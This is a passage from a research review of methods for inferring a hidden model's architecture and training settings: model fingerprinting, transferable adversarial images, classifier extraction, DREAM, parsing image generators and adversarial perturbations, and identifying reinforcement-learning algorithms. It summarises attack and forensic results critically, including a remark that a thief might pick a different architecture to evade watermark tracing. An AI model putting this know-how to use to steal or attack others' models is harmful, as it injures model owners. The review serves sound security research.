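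If a service simply runs a public network, an attacker may be able to identify exactly which one. *FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tested this on more than 1,000 models, consisting of 35 public ImageNet models and variants of them, such as versions with compressed weights. When the hidden model was in this collection, the attacker needed at most five ordinary images to identify it, each chosen to rule out as many remaining candidates as possible. If the service returned its five most likely labels, one image was enough to identify the original model in 90% of cases. The attacker can then download that model and have white-box access to it. The method cannot identify a model that its owner trained from scratch, since there is nothing to compare it with.

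### Adversarial images and why they transfer

Adversarial images fool a classifier with changes that are often invisible to people. To make one, an attacker calculates how each pixel affects the loss, as in kennen-i, but moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. The changes can be tiny because there are so many of them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the score for the correct class were a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 0.001 or −0.001, shifting each number by 0.01 in the right direction would lower the score by about 1.5.

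This calculation requires access to the inside of the network. An attacker without access can estimate the slopes with thousands or even millions of queries per image, or make the image on a different network and hope that it also fools the target. In the simplified example, if the target's weights had the same sign as the other network's for 80% of the numbers, the change would lower the target's score by 0.9. If only 60% of the signs agreed, it would lower the score by 0.3.

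Real networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but transfer between them still depends on whether they react similarly to small changes in the image. Networks in the same family process images through the same kinds of layers, so they probably react more similarly than networks from different families. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses transfer to measure how similar 69 ImageNet classifiers are.

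### How much knowing the family helps

Oh and colleagues made adversarial images on networks from each family and tested them on target networks they had not used to make the images. The table shows the percentage of 100 test images that the targets misclassified. "Mix" means images made on one network from each family at once.

| Images made on | SqueezeNet | VGG | VGG-BatchNorm | ResNet | DenseNet |
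|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 38 | 32 | 28 | 30 | 29 |
| SqueezeNet | 64 | 49 | 45 | 39 | 35 |
| VGG | 62 | 96 | 96 | 57 | 52 |
| VGG-BatchNorm | 50 | 85 | 95 | 47 | 44 |
| ResNet | 64 | 72 | 78 | 87 | 77 |
| DenseNet | 58 | 63 | 70 | 76 | 90 |
| Mix | 70 | 93 | 93 | 75 | 80 |

They then compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge:

| What the attacker knows | Misclassified images |
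|---|---|
| Everything (white box) | 100% |
| The true family | 86.2% |
| The family predicted by the metamodel | 85.7% |
| Nothing, so uses the mix | 82.2% |

Predicting the family therefore adds 3.5 percentage points, a small gain for a test on 100 images. With that many images, a misclassification rate of 82% for a single network has a standard error of almost four points, and averaging over networks doesn't reduce it much if they were all tested on the same images.

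The results behind the average also vary widely between families. Images made on the target's own family did better than those made on the mix by 12 points for ResNet and 10 for DenseNet, but by only two or three for the two VGG families. For SqueezeNet they did six points worse, presumably because the attacker had only one other SqueezeNet to work with, compared with five networks in the mix. The advantage looks real for ResNet and DenseNet, but a different selection of families could have noticeably raised or lowered the average.

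The value of the prediction depends on what the attacker would otherwise do. Someone who picked one of the five families at random would fool the target on about 66% of images, and knowing the right family would raise that rate by 20 percentage points. The mix provides most of that benefit without querying the target.

Wrong predictions did less harm than expected. Using the wrong family loses about 25 points on average, so a metamodel that is wrong 5% to 10% of the time should lose one to two and a half points compared with knowing the true family, but it lost only half a point. One likely explanation is that it mostly confused VGG with VGG-BatchNorm, and adversarial images transfer well between the two.

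### Other ways to choose a source network

Later experiments also found that adversarial images work well against a network when they are made on another network from the same family. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested images made on small networks against larger ones. DenseNet-201 normally classifies 74.8% of their test images correctly. Images made on DenseNet-121 reduced this to 8.5%, while images made on networks from three other families reduced it to 15%, 27% and 34%.

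However, how the source network was trained can matter as much as its family. Adversarial training, a common defence, teaches a network to classify adversarial images correctly. When Awad and colleagues used an adversarially trained EfficientNet as the source, DenseNet-201's accuracy fell to 10.1%, almost as low as with a source from its own family. In attacks on a large vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the same EfficientNet was a better source than a small vision transformer with ordinary training.

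The difference was larger when the target was also adversarially trained. Attacks built on an ordinary DenseNet-121 left an adversarially trained DenseNet-201 with 46.6% accuracy, while attacks built on adversarially trained networks from three convolutional families left it with between 7% and 9%. An attacker facing this target would gain far more from knowing how it was trained than from knowing its family.

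Attackers can also look for sources whose attacks transfer well in general. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) compared 48 ImageNet models on a scale where 1 means the attack needs as little distortion as a white-box attack, and 0 means it needs as much as a black-box attack with 2,000 queries. The comparison excluded sources with the target's own architecture. With one attack method, a random source scored −0.16, and the source whose answers most resembled the target's scored 0.18. Choosing the source that worked best on other models for each image gave 0.38 without any queries to the target. Combining the two criteria gave 0.40, so information about the target added very little.

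These scores don't measure the value of knowing the family, because models from the target's family were excluded. Within some families, scores were close to 0.7, better than any selection method achieved. But a model from another family was sometimes a better source, such as an EfficientNet that worked better than a MixNet for attacking another MixNet. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) found no consistent correlation between transfer and the similarity of 20 networks' internal representations. But the similarity scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which would make a correlation hard to detect.

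When a model is assembled from several parts, an attacker may need to identify one particular part. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) tests this on OpenVLA, which controls robots based on images and instructions. Image patches designed on the model OpenVLA was developed from reduced the robot's success rate to between 33% and 41%, depending on the method. Patches from a model with the same language component but a different visual one left it at 44% to 45%. Patches from a model with neither component did little better than random patches.

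### Protecting photographs

Oh and colleagues also suggest using such knowledge to protect faces in photographs from automatic recognition. Their experiment used ImageNet classes instead of faces, so it supports this idea only indirectly. Protecting a published photograph is also harder than an ordinary attack, which may need to fool only one classifier, because it requires fooling every recognizer that anyone runs on the photograph, including future ones. Images designed against a mix of families seem better suited to that than images designed against one predicted family.

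### Does a copy need the same architecture?

An attacker who copies a classifier by training a substitute on its outputs would naturally choose the target's own architecture. A network with the same architecture can in principle reproduce the target exactly, which a different one may not be able to do. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) add that adversarial images made on a matching copy transfer better to the target. Matching the architecture therefore makes most sense for an attacker who wants to use the copy to make adversarial images.

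The argument against matching the target's architecture is that a substitute rarely comes close to an exact copy. It has to learn the task from a limited number of answers, and a strong general-purpose network may do that better, especially if it has already learned useful features from another dataset.

*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) tested 180 attack configurations on three classifiers for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The targets were a SimpleNet with about 5 million parameters and two ResNet-34s with about 21 million each, one trained from scratch and one pretrained on ImageNet. They returned only labels. The table shows how often each copy agreed with its target on 10,000 test images, after 1,000 and 45,000 queries with original CIFAR-10 images. Bold marks copies with the same architecture as their target.

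| Copy | SimpleNet target | ResNet-34 target, from scratch | ResNet-34 target, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | **50.4% / 90.6%** | 51.0% / 91.4% | 48.2% / 90.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 81.3% / 91.7% | 82.5% / 93.4% | 82.7% / 95.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 80.0% / 92.0% | **78.7% / 93.5%** | **81.8% / 96.8%** |

When the target was SimpleNet, the SimpleNet copy was the worst of the three, by about 30 points with 1,000 queries. But the ResNet copies were pretrained on ImageNet and the SimpleNet copies were not, so comparing the two ResNet copies is fairer. With 1,000 queries, ResNet-18 copied both ResNet-34 targets better than ResNet-34 did. With 45,000, ResNet-34 was ahead by 0.1 and 1.4 points, but it was also slightly ahead on the SimpleNet target, whose architecture it did not match, so its larger size may explain at least part of the lead.

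Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that attackers should choose an architecture that suits the amount and complexity of their data, rather than one that matches the target. Matching matters even less to an attacker who mainly wants an accurate classifier. The ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet correctly classified 96.3% of the test images, compared with 91.8% for SimpleNet itself.

In another of their tests, every copy was a SimpleNet trained from scratch on its target's labels for computer-generated images, which avoids the problem of unequal pretraining. With 5,000 to 20,000 queries, agreement was three to five percentage points higher for the SimpleNet target than for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, which suggests some benefit from matching architectures. With 45,000 queries, the target's architecture made almost no difference, as agreement was 68.3% for both. Agreement for the pretrained ResNet-34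 was 17 points lower, at 51.0%.

*DeepTracer* (2025) also reports that matching the target's architecture helped slightly in an attack on a VGG-like CIFAR-10 classifier. A copy with the same architecture was 83.5% accurate, compared with 81.2% to 83.3% for copies with other architectures. But matching also made the copy easier to trace. The owner had watermarked the original with a set of unusual responses that can help to prove theft. The matching copy reproduced the watermark 83.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for an AlexNet and 42.3% for a much deeper DenseNet. A thief who knew the target's architecture might therefore have good reason to choose a different one.

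Most of this evidence comes from small images and older convolutional networks. None of the 47 papers in the review by Oliynyk and colleagues attacked an EfficientNet or a vision transformer, so it is unclear whether matching matters more for those architectures.

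## Predicting attributes when the training data is unknown

Oh and colleagues trained both their meta-training models and their black boxes on MNIST. Outsiders can rarely train on the same data as a commercial service, because providers usually keep their training data private. In *DREAM*, which first appeared in 2023, Li and colleagues showed how much kennen depends on having that data and proposed a method that needs only other datasets with the same classes.

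They demonstrated the problem with photos, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, including dogs and elephants. The drop from 80% to 40% mentioned earlier comes from a kennen metamodel trained only on cartoon classifiers. They gave it three black boxes with identical architectures, one trained on each style, and it did well only on the cartoon one. One black box per style is very little evidence, but in their main experiments, which used 1,000 per style, kennen's accuracy was still only 43% to 48% on styles missing from its training, compared with 39.8% for guessing.

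### How a new dataset misleads the metamodel

A network's outputs depend on its training data as well as its design. Suppose that, for one query image, cartoon classifiers give "horse" a probability of 30% if they use max-pooling and 20% if they don't. A metamodel can tell them apart with a cutoff of 25%. If photo classifiers give 50% with max-pooling and 40% without it for the same image, they are all above the cutoff, so the metamodel always predicts max-pooling. If half of them use max-pooling, it is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, even though max-pooling still raises the probability by ten points.

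A second image could solve the problem. Suppose its "horse" probability is 10% for cartoon classifiers and 30% for photo classifiers, with or without max-pooling. Subtracting the second image's probability from the first's then gives 20 points with max-pooling and 10 without it, so a cutoff of 15 points distinguishes the two whichever dataset the network was trained on.

DREAM searches for combinations of outputs like this automatically. The hope is that if a combination stays the same between cartoons and photos, it will also stay the same for sketches, which the attacker has not used. Machine-learning researchers call this problem out-of-distribution generalization.

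### Training against discriminators

The attack has five parts:

1. The attacker collects several datasets with the target's classes and trains thousands of networks with known attributes on each.
2. The attacker picks 100 query images, with equal numbers from each dataset, and sends them all to every network. With seven classes, each network returns 700 probabilities.
3. A small neural network, the generator G, condenses these 700 numbers into 128 features. The same generator processes the outputs of all the networks.
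4. For each dataset i, a discriminator Dᵢ takes the features and estimates the probability that they came from a network trained on dataset i.
5. A classifier predicts the attributes from the features.

The generator and the discriminators have opposite objectives. Let x be a network's list of outputs, and let

Vᵢ = average of ln Dᵢ(G(x)) over networks trained on dataset i, plus, for each other dataset, the average of ln(1 − Dᵢ(G(x))) over its networks

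Training adjusts each discriminator to increase Vᵢ and the generator to decrease it. Suppose there are two datasets, and the cartoon discriminator gives a probability of 90% for cartoon classifiers and 20% for photo classifiers. Its Vᵢ is then ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 = −0.33. If the generator changes the features until they look the same for both groups, the discriminator can do no better than give 50% for both, and Vᵢ falls to −1.39.

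A generator that produced the same features for every network would achieve this too, but the features would be useless for predicting attributes. The full objective therefore includes the classifier's cross-entropy loss, multiplied by a constant c:

V₁ + … + Vₘ + c × classification loss

Training alternates between improving the discriminators and improving the generator and classifier together. The attacker then sends the target the same 100 images and passes its answers through the generator and the classifier.

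Li and colleagues warn that making the datasets look too similar can erase information about the attributes, and that the best balance differs between attributes. But accuracy hardly changed when they varied c, which controls this balance, over a wide range, so the balance may matter less than they suggest.

### About one more correct attribute than guessing

For the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained 10,000 networks on each of the three picture styles and each of four collections of handwritten digits. In each test, the black boxes were trained on one of these datasets, and the meta-training models were trained on the other styles or the other digit collections.

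The networks were small and convolutional, much like those of Oh and colleagues. Li and colleagues predicted nine attributes, which allow 5,184 combinations. They dropped ensembles, the number of parameters and the two attributes of the training data from Oh and colleagues' list, and added batch normalization.

The table shows the average accuracy over the nine attributes. The third column gives the best result among four existing methods for handling a change of dataset.

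| Black boxes trained on | kennen | Best existing method | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 47.5% | 48.0% | 52.4% |
| Cartoons | 45.9% | 45.9% | 48.7% |
| Sketches | 43.3% | 44.5% | 51.5% |
| MNIST | 50.2% | 51.8% | 53.5% |
| EMNIST | 50.1% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| DIDA | 45.1% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| USPS | 44.2% | 45.4% | 48.0% |

DREAM had the highest average on every dataset. The only version of kennen that Li and colleagues compared it with uses ordinary images, so DREAM's lead might be smaller against kennen-io.

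All of these results are much closer to chance than to perfect accuracy. Averaged over the seven datasets, DREAM's accuracy was 51.7%, which closes about 20% of the gap between chance and 100%, while kennen closed about 11%. On average, guessing gets 3.6 of the nine attributes right, kennen gets 4.2 and DREAM gets 4.7. If errors were independent, DREAM would get all nine right for roughly one black box in 500.

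The averages for individual attributes over the seven datasets are:

| Attribute | Chance | kennen | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 50.0% | 64.7% | 71.7% |
| Max-pooling | 50.0% | 57.4% | 64.0% |
| Dropout | 50.0% | 51.1% | 60.5% |
| Kernel size | 50.0% | 55.1% | 59.0% |
| Activation function | 25.0% | 41.4% | 44.2% |
| Optimizer | 33.3% | 38.0% | 42.5% |
| Batch size | 33.3% | 37.3% | 42.2% |
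| Fully connected layers | 33.3% | 37.7% | 40.7% |
| Convolutional layers | 33.3% | 36.8% | 40.3% |

Attributes are much harder to predict when the training data is unknown. For MNIST black boxes, DREAM predicted dropout with 62.3% accuracy and the optimizer with 45.4%. With known training data, kennen-o reached 94.6% and 71.8%. The two sets of networks differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain such a large drop.

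Batch normalization was the only attribute that was sometimes easy to detect. DREAM's accuracy for it was 91.0% on EMNIST classifiers but 59.7% on DIDA classifiers. An attacker who doesn't know the target's training data has no good way to tell which figure is closer to their own case.

Neither more queries nor a larger meta-training set (5,000 models instead of 1,000) improved DREAM's accuracy. By contrast, kennen's accuracy was still rising at 5,000 models when the training data was known. DREAM may be limited mainly by how much evidence of a network's design stays the same between datasets. If so, adding datasets might help more than adding networks.

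### Harder tests and a use for the predictions

In one harder test, the meta-training models were trained on only five of the seven classes. DREAM's average accuracy in predicting the attributes of sketch classifiers fell from 51.5% to 50.0%.

In another test, no black box had the same combination of attributes as any meta-training model. Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 51.5% for photo classifiers, compared with 52.4% in the main test. This result is doubtful because the nine accuracies behind it nearly duplicate DREAM's main results for sketch classifiers. Three are identical to two decimals, and the others differ by at most 0.25 points. The table may contain figures for the wrong dataset.

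Li and colleagues also used DREAM's predictions to help copy a classifier with MAZE, an existing extraction method. The copy with the predicted architecture reached 62.8% accuracy, better than a copy with a random architecture and close to one with the target's own. On the same assumption of independent errors, DREAM would get all seven architecture attributes right only about 1% of the time, so the copy probably did well with a partly wrong architecture. This fits the other evidence that a copy doesn't need to match its target exactly.

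### What the attacker still has to know

DREAM's attacker has to know the target's classes and find other datasets that contain them. Li and colleagues point out that cloud services usually disclose the classes. Finding such datasets is easy for digits or dogs, but would be much harder for, say, a manufacturer's own defect categories.

If a model's purpose is undocumented, the attacker must first infer it. Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Adaptive Domain Inference Attack with Concept Hierarchy*, study attacks that infer a model's area of application. *Finding Input Data Domains of Image Classification Models with Hard-Label Black-Box Access* (2024) addresses a similar problem for models that return only labels. It describes the task as ill-posed and uses three criteria, including how general a candidate domain is, to narrow the answers. An attacker could use such a method before DREAM, but a mistake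 about the domain would make DREAM's predictions even less reliable.

DREAM also needs a probability for every class. Kennen-o did barely better than chance with only the top label, even when the attacker had the training data, so DREAM would probably fail against a service that returns only labels.

Like kennen, DREAM can only choose from a fixed list of attribute values. The journal version by Li and colleagues (2024) adds CIFAR classifiers, a longer list of attributes and vision transformers, and gives the compute required as 45 GPU-days. No one seems to have published an independent replication of DREAM.

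### Clues in published plots and datasets

Sometimes an attacker can predict a model's attributes without querying it, because its owner has published something that depends on them. In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Words*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) used t-SNE plots of a classifier's internal features, which researchers often publish to show how well it separates the classes. They trained 2,250 networks per dataset, plotted each one's features, and trained an image classifier to predict a network's settings from its plot. For CIFAR-10, the image classifier identified which of six architectures the plotted network used 77.1% of the time. However, the attacker in this test knew what kind of data the target had been trained on, so Li and colleagues' objection to kennen also applies.

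*Turning Black Box into White Box* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker has similar data but not the real training set. The attack targets dataset distillation, which condenses a large dataset into a small synthetic one that can train a network about as well. An owner might publish the synthetic dataset, believing that it keeps the real data private.

The attacker distils similar public data with many combinations of architecture and distillation algorithm, trains a network on each result, and records its loss curve. The attacker then trains a metamodel to identify the combination from the loss curve. Finally, the attacker trains a network on the published dataset and gives its loss curve to the metamodel to predict which combination produced that dataset.

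Chen and colleagues report that the attack accurately identifies both the architecture and the training algorithm using substitute data, but their substitute data was very close to the real data. For CIFAR-10 they used CINIC-10, which includes images from CIFAR-10, and for Tiny ImageNet they used ImageNet, the dataset it came from. These are much smaller changes than going from photos to sketches. They also prove that two sufficiently similar datasets produce similar loss curves when the networks share an architecture and starting weights. This helps explain why the attack can work, but it doesn't prove that different architectures produce different curves, which the attack also requires.

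### Recovering an architecture without a list

An attacker can avoid the fixed list for fully connected ReLU networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) describes an attack that recovers the number of layers and the width of each hidden layer along with the weights. Earlier attacks of this kind required the attacker to know the architecture. In the new attack, which builds on a method for recovering the weights, the attacker looks for signs during the recovery that depend on the architecture and uses them to work out the structure without comparing the target with other networks.

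The attack does not recover training settings such as the optimizer or batch size. Predicting these from the recovered weights, as Eilertsen and colleagues did, would again take a large collection of networks with known settings.

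## Inferring a model's design from images it produced or was attacked with

An investigator who finds a fake photograph online, or an image altered to fool a classifier, usually can't query the model behind it. Kennen and DREAM don't help then, because they need to send the model chosen inputs. Researchers at Michigan State University and their collaborators have tried to infer a model's design from the images alone, a task they call model parsing. They started with models that generate images, then moved to models that attackers use to make adversarial images.

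### Fingerprints of image generators

The way a generative model builds an image can leave faint regularities in it. For example, a network that repeatedly enlarges a small image may leave a fine repeating pattern that people don't notice. Earlier researchers used such traces to detect fake images or to identify which of several known generators had made them. In *Reverse Engineering of Generative Models*, Asnani, Yin and colleagues (2021) tried to predict the design of generators that their system had not been trained on.

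The dataset contains 1,000 images from each of 116 generators. Of these generators, 81 are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. It also lists 25 facts about each generator, taken from published descriptions. Nine are numbers, such as how many layers, filters and parameters the generator has. Six are architecture choices, such as the activation function and the type of normalization. The other ten each record whether training used a particular type of loss function.

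The first part of the system is a network that turns an image into an estimated fingerprint, another image of the same size. Because nobody knows what a generator's true fingerprint looks like, training favours estimates with properties that earlier research had found in such traces: a low magnitude, little coarse structure, a strong repeating pattern, and similar energy in the horizontal and vertical directions.

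A second network predicts the 25 settings from the fingerprint. Before training it, Asnani and colleagues sorted the generators into 11 to 15 groups with similar settings. One branch predicts the typical settings of the generator's group, and another predicts how the generator differs from them. If the group averages 30 layers and the second branch predicts four more, the network predicts 34.

### Results on unseen generators

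Asnani and colleagues trained the system on 104 generators, tested it on the other 12, and repeated this for four different test sets. For the nine numbers, they measured the average error on a scale where 0 is the smallest value in the collection and 1 is the largest.

| Method | Error on numbers | Accuracy on architecture choices | Accuracy on loss functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same system, trained on shuffled settings | 0.184 | 57.5% | 71.6% |
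| Always the average or most common value | 0.164 | 60.4% | 73.6% |
| System without the fingerprint properties | 0.170 | 66.3% | 76.3% |
| Full system | 0.149 | 70.6% | 79.2% |

Compared with always guessing the average or most common value, the full system reduced the error on numerical values by 9% and raised accuracy by about ten percentage points for architecture choices and six for loss functions. The generators have between 5 and 95 layers, so an error of 0.149 would mean missing by about 13 layers. The improvement on numerical values was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the test compares errors sample by sample, and all the samples come from just 48 generators.

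The groups were essential. Without them, a single branch that predicted the settings directly was 59.3% accurate for architecture choices and 63.3% for loss functions, worse than always guessing the most common value. The system therefore seems to work largely by placing a new generator among similar known ones, and may be of little use for a design unlike any of them.

Asnani and colleagues suggest that model parsing would be useful in practice with an error below 0.1 and an F1 score above 90%. (The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found.) Their own method falls short of this standard. They summarize its results as 0.14 and 80%, which is a little generous, since the detailed results are an error of 0.149 and F1 scores of 72% for architecture choices and 81% for loss functions.

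It also works better with several images from the same generator. In a test on face generators, the error on numerical values fell from 0.215 with one image to 0.151 with ten, but using more than 100 made almost no further difference.

According to Asnani and colleagues, the fingerprints don't depend on what the images show, because a classifier trained on them could not learn to tell faces from digits or other content. But the system's error on six face generators was 0.118 after training on all the remaining generators, including other face generators, and 0.213 after training only on those that make other kinds of images. This may be because face generators tend to have different architectures from the rest. Either way, an investigator needs a reference collection that includes generators similar to the unknown one.

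### Diffusion models and a later system

Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Asnani and colleagues tested their system on seven of these, three at a time, with the other four in the training set. The error on numerical settings was 0.189, higher than in the main test but lower than the 0.240 for shuffled settings. They take this as a sign that the method will work on future models, but the evidence is weak because the system had always trained on other diffusion models, and the comparison omits the baseline of guessing the average or most common value.

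*Tracing Hyperparameter Dependencies for Model Parsing via Learnable Graph Pooling Network* (Guo, Asnani and colleagues, 2023) expanded the collection to 140 generators, including Stable Diffusion and other diffusion models, and redesigned both parts of the system. Most image classifiers shrink an image as they process it, which discards fine detail. The new system keeps a full-resolution version throughout because that detail contains much of the trace.

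It also uses correlations between settings. For example, generators with more layers usually have more parameters, and few train with both absolute and squared pixel differences as losses. Guo and colleagues represent the settings as points in a graph, link those that often occur together, and use the evidence for each setting to help predict those linked to it.

The table shows results for unseen generators from the larger collection. ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier that they adapted to predict the settings.

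| System | Error on numbers | Accuracy on architecture choices | Accuracy on loss functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.163 | 69.0% | 77.7% |
| Asnani and colleagues | 0.139 | 70.8% | 78.9% |
| Guo and colleagues | 0.120 | 77.5% | 83.3% |

The new system is clearly better than the old one, which hardly beat an ordinary classifier on architecture choices and loss functions. But part of the new system's high score comes from the collection of generators used. Its F1 score for architecture choices was 74.3% on the original 116 generators and 79.5% on the larger collection of 140. Guo and colleagues think the score rose because diffusion models have similar architectures, which makes their settings easier to predict. If so, a baseline that always predicts the most common value might also score higher, but their main comparison doesn't include one.

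They count 37 settings instead of 25, apparently because they split each multiple-choice setting into several yes-or-no labels. Like kennen and DREAM, the system can't identify anything outside its list, such as the LeakyReLU activation function.

### Why an adversarial image contains traces of a network

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel value in an image by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases a network's loss. The resulting perturbation therefore records the sign of the loss gradient for each pixel value.

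Those slopes depend on the network's design as well as its weights. Suppose a network has one convolutional layer, and only one of its units is active for a certain image. With a 3 × 3 filter, only a block of at most nine pixels can affect that unit, so the perturbation is confined to that block. With a 7 × 7 filter, the block can have up to 49 pixels. Real networks combine the effects of many units over many layers, so nobody could identify the filter size by eye, but a classifier might learn to detect it.

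Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, trained such a classifier. They used 135 image classifiers as victims, one for each combination of:

- five architectures (ResNet9, ResNet18, ResNet20, VGG11 and VGG13)
- three kernel sizes (3, 5 and 7)
- three activation functions (ReLU, tanh and ELU)
- three levels of weight sparsity, the share of weights set to zero to simplify the network (0%, 37.5% and 62.5%).

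They attacked the victims with seven methods and trained a small convolutional network, the parser, to predict all the attributes at once, as kennen's metamodel does. Training minimizes the sum of the attributes' cross-entropy losses.

An investigator normally has only the altered image, so Yao and colleagues added a denoising network that estimates the perturbation from it. They trained this network together with the parser to minimize the parser's loss plus the average absolute difference between the estimated and true perturbations. An investigator who finds the original image can instead subtract it from the altered one to get the perturbation.

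### How accuracy depends on the attack

The table gives the parser's average accuracy for kernel size, activation function and sparsity on ResNet9 victims trained on CIFAR-10. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

| Attack | How it finds the perturbation | Full image | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step using the slopes | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
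| PGD | Several smaller steps using the slopes | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| CW | Many steps, while keeping the change small | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
| NES | Slopes estimated from queries | 40.8% | 58.9% | 83.3% |
| Square | Random search using queries | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

Attacks that use the model's exact gradients leave the clearest traces of its design. Square tries random changes without using gradients, so even its true perturbation reveals little. The parser identifies the attributes almost perfectly from CW's perturbation alone, but that perturbation is so faint that the parser does barely better than guessing when given the full attacked image.

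A model's design is easier to infer from the full attacked image when the attack is stronger. When Yao and colleagues let FGSM change each pixel value by 16 instead of 4, on a scale of 0 to 255, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 90.2%. When they used the true perturbation instead of the full image, accuracy was about 97% at both strengths.

Getting every attribute right is harder when the parser must also predict the architecture. Using estimated perturbations, the parser got all four attributes right for 46% of PGD images and 19% of CW images, compared with less than 1% for guessing. Sparsity was the hardest attribute to predict.

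These tests used new images but the same 135 networks as in training. Each combination of attributes had only one network, so the parser may have learned to recognize individual networks instead of the general effects of, say, a larger kernel. A more convincing test would train a second network with each combination, from different starting weights, and test the parser only on attacks against these new networks. The experiments on image generators don't have this problem, because they tested on generators left out of training.

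### Unfamiliar attacks and transfer

Accuracy is lower when the parser is tested on an attack method that was not in its training data. It drops least when the training and test methods are similar, such as two that limit the largest change to any pixel, or two that estimate gradients from queries. Training on four methods at once improved results on the other methods, except for Square. Yao and colleagues found that accuracy also drops if the attack strength or the victim's architecture differs from those in training. Attacks on adversarially trained networks were much harder to parse, even when the parser had trained on such attacks.

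If an attacker makes an image on one network and uses it against another, the perturbation contains traces of the first network. An investigator could therefore learn something about the attacker's tools, but not about the target. Yao and colleagues tested this with 27 versions of ResNet9. Attacks made on ReLU networks were harder to transfer to tanh or ELU networks, and the parser seldom confused ReLU with either. Attacks transferred more easily between networks that differed only in sparsity, and the parser often confused those networks with each other.

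When two networks have similar slopes, an attack on one also works on the other and looks like an attack on the other, which explains both results. The attacks that transfer best therefore tend to be the hardest for investigators to trace. *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification* (Joshi, Thebaud et al., 2024) applies the same idea to audio, identifying which model an attacker used to make a recording that fools speaker identification.

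### Investigators and competitors

The US defence research agency DARPA helped fund both generator studies, and Yao and colleagues connect their work to DARPA's programme on the reverse engineering of deception. One proposed use is detecting coordinated disinformation. If the settings predicted from two fake images are very similar, the same generator may have made both, even if investigators have never encountered it.

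Asnani and colleagues' system could tell whether two images came from the same generator with 80.6% accuracy, and Guo and colleagues' newer system with 85.9%. At a threshold that wrongly links 5% of pairs from different generators, Guo and colleagues' system detects 77.2% of pairs from the same one. If an investigator compared 1,000 pairs, ten of which shared a generator, it would correctly flag about eight pairs and wrongly flag about 50. Even a correct match would mean little if the generator were a public one with millions of users. The results could help an investigator decide where to look next, but they would be poor evidence against anyone.

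If the investigator has a list of suspected generators, identifying the right one is easier than predicting its design. The system built by Asnani and colleagues was 99.7% accurate at deciding whether a face image was real or came from one of four known generators. But when Guo and colleagues added two newer generators, its accuracy fell to 81.1%, while their own system reached 88.1%.

*Where Did I Come From?* instead tests whether a particular model made an image by searching for an input that would reproduce it. *How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?* (2024) notes that, for diffusion models that work on a compressed version of the image, searching through the whole model is difficult because the investigator doesn't know which settings the user chose, such as the sampler (the procedure that removes the noise). Resizing and compression, which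 are common when people share images online, could remove some of the fine detail that parsing relies on.

Competitors have less to gain, because an estimated layer count that is off by 13 would save them few of the trials needed to find the best architecture and hyperparameters. Buying more images from a rival's service would soon stop improving the estimate. Precise answers could be valuable, since Zhang and colleagues point out that this search takes expertise as well as many trials.

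A competitor could also attack a rival's classifier and infer its design from the resulting perturbations, which they would know exactly. Without access to the classifier's gradients, they would need a query-based attack such as NES. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, NES used up to 5,000 queries per image, whereas Kennen needs about 100 queries in total.

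## Identifying an agent's learning algorithm and a text generator's sampling settings

An agent that plays a game shows only its moves, and many text generators show only their words, so an outsider can't see the probabilities behind these choices. A long enough record of the choices can still reveal which learning algorithm trained the agent or which sampling settings the generator uses.

### Five ways to learn the same game

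In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards for certain outcomes, such as winning a point. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation, to increase the total reward.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, tried to copy deep reinforcement learning agents by observing their actions. The attacker can run the target agent in its usual environment and record each situation and the action the agent takes, but doesn't know the agent's network, its learning algorithm or the probability it gives each action. The attacker first identifies the learning algorithm and then uses it to train a copy.

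The experiments used two standard environments. In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Atari Pong, it plays a video version of table tennis with six possible actions. The agents learned with DQN, PPO, ACER, ACKTR or A2C. DQN estimates the long-term reward of every possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The other four are actor-critic methods, which train one network to choose actions and another to evaluate them.

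For each environment, Chen and colleagues trained agents with every algorithm and kept 50 per algorithm that scored above a threshold. They recorded 50 sequences of up to 200 actions from each agent, or 12,500 in all. They then trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence in order, to identify the algorithm used to train each agent.

The order matters because two agents can choose each action equally often but in different sequences. For example, one agent might balance the pole by alternating left and right pushes, and another by pushing twice to the left and then twice to the right. Both push left half the time. On Cart-Pole, the recurrent network was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 60% for an ordinary neural network, about 45% for two simpler classifiers and 20% for guessing.

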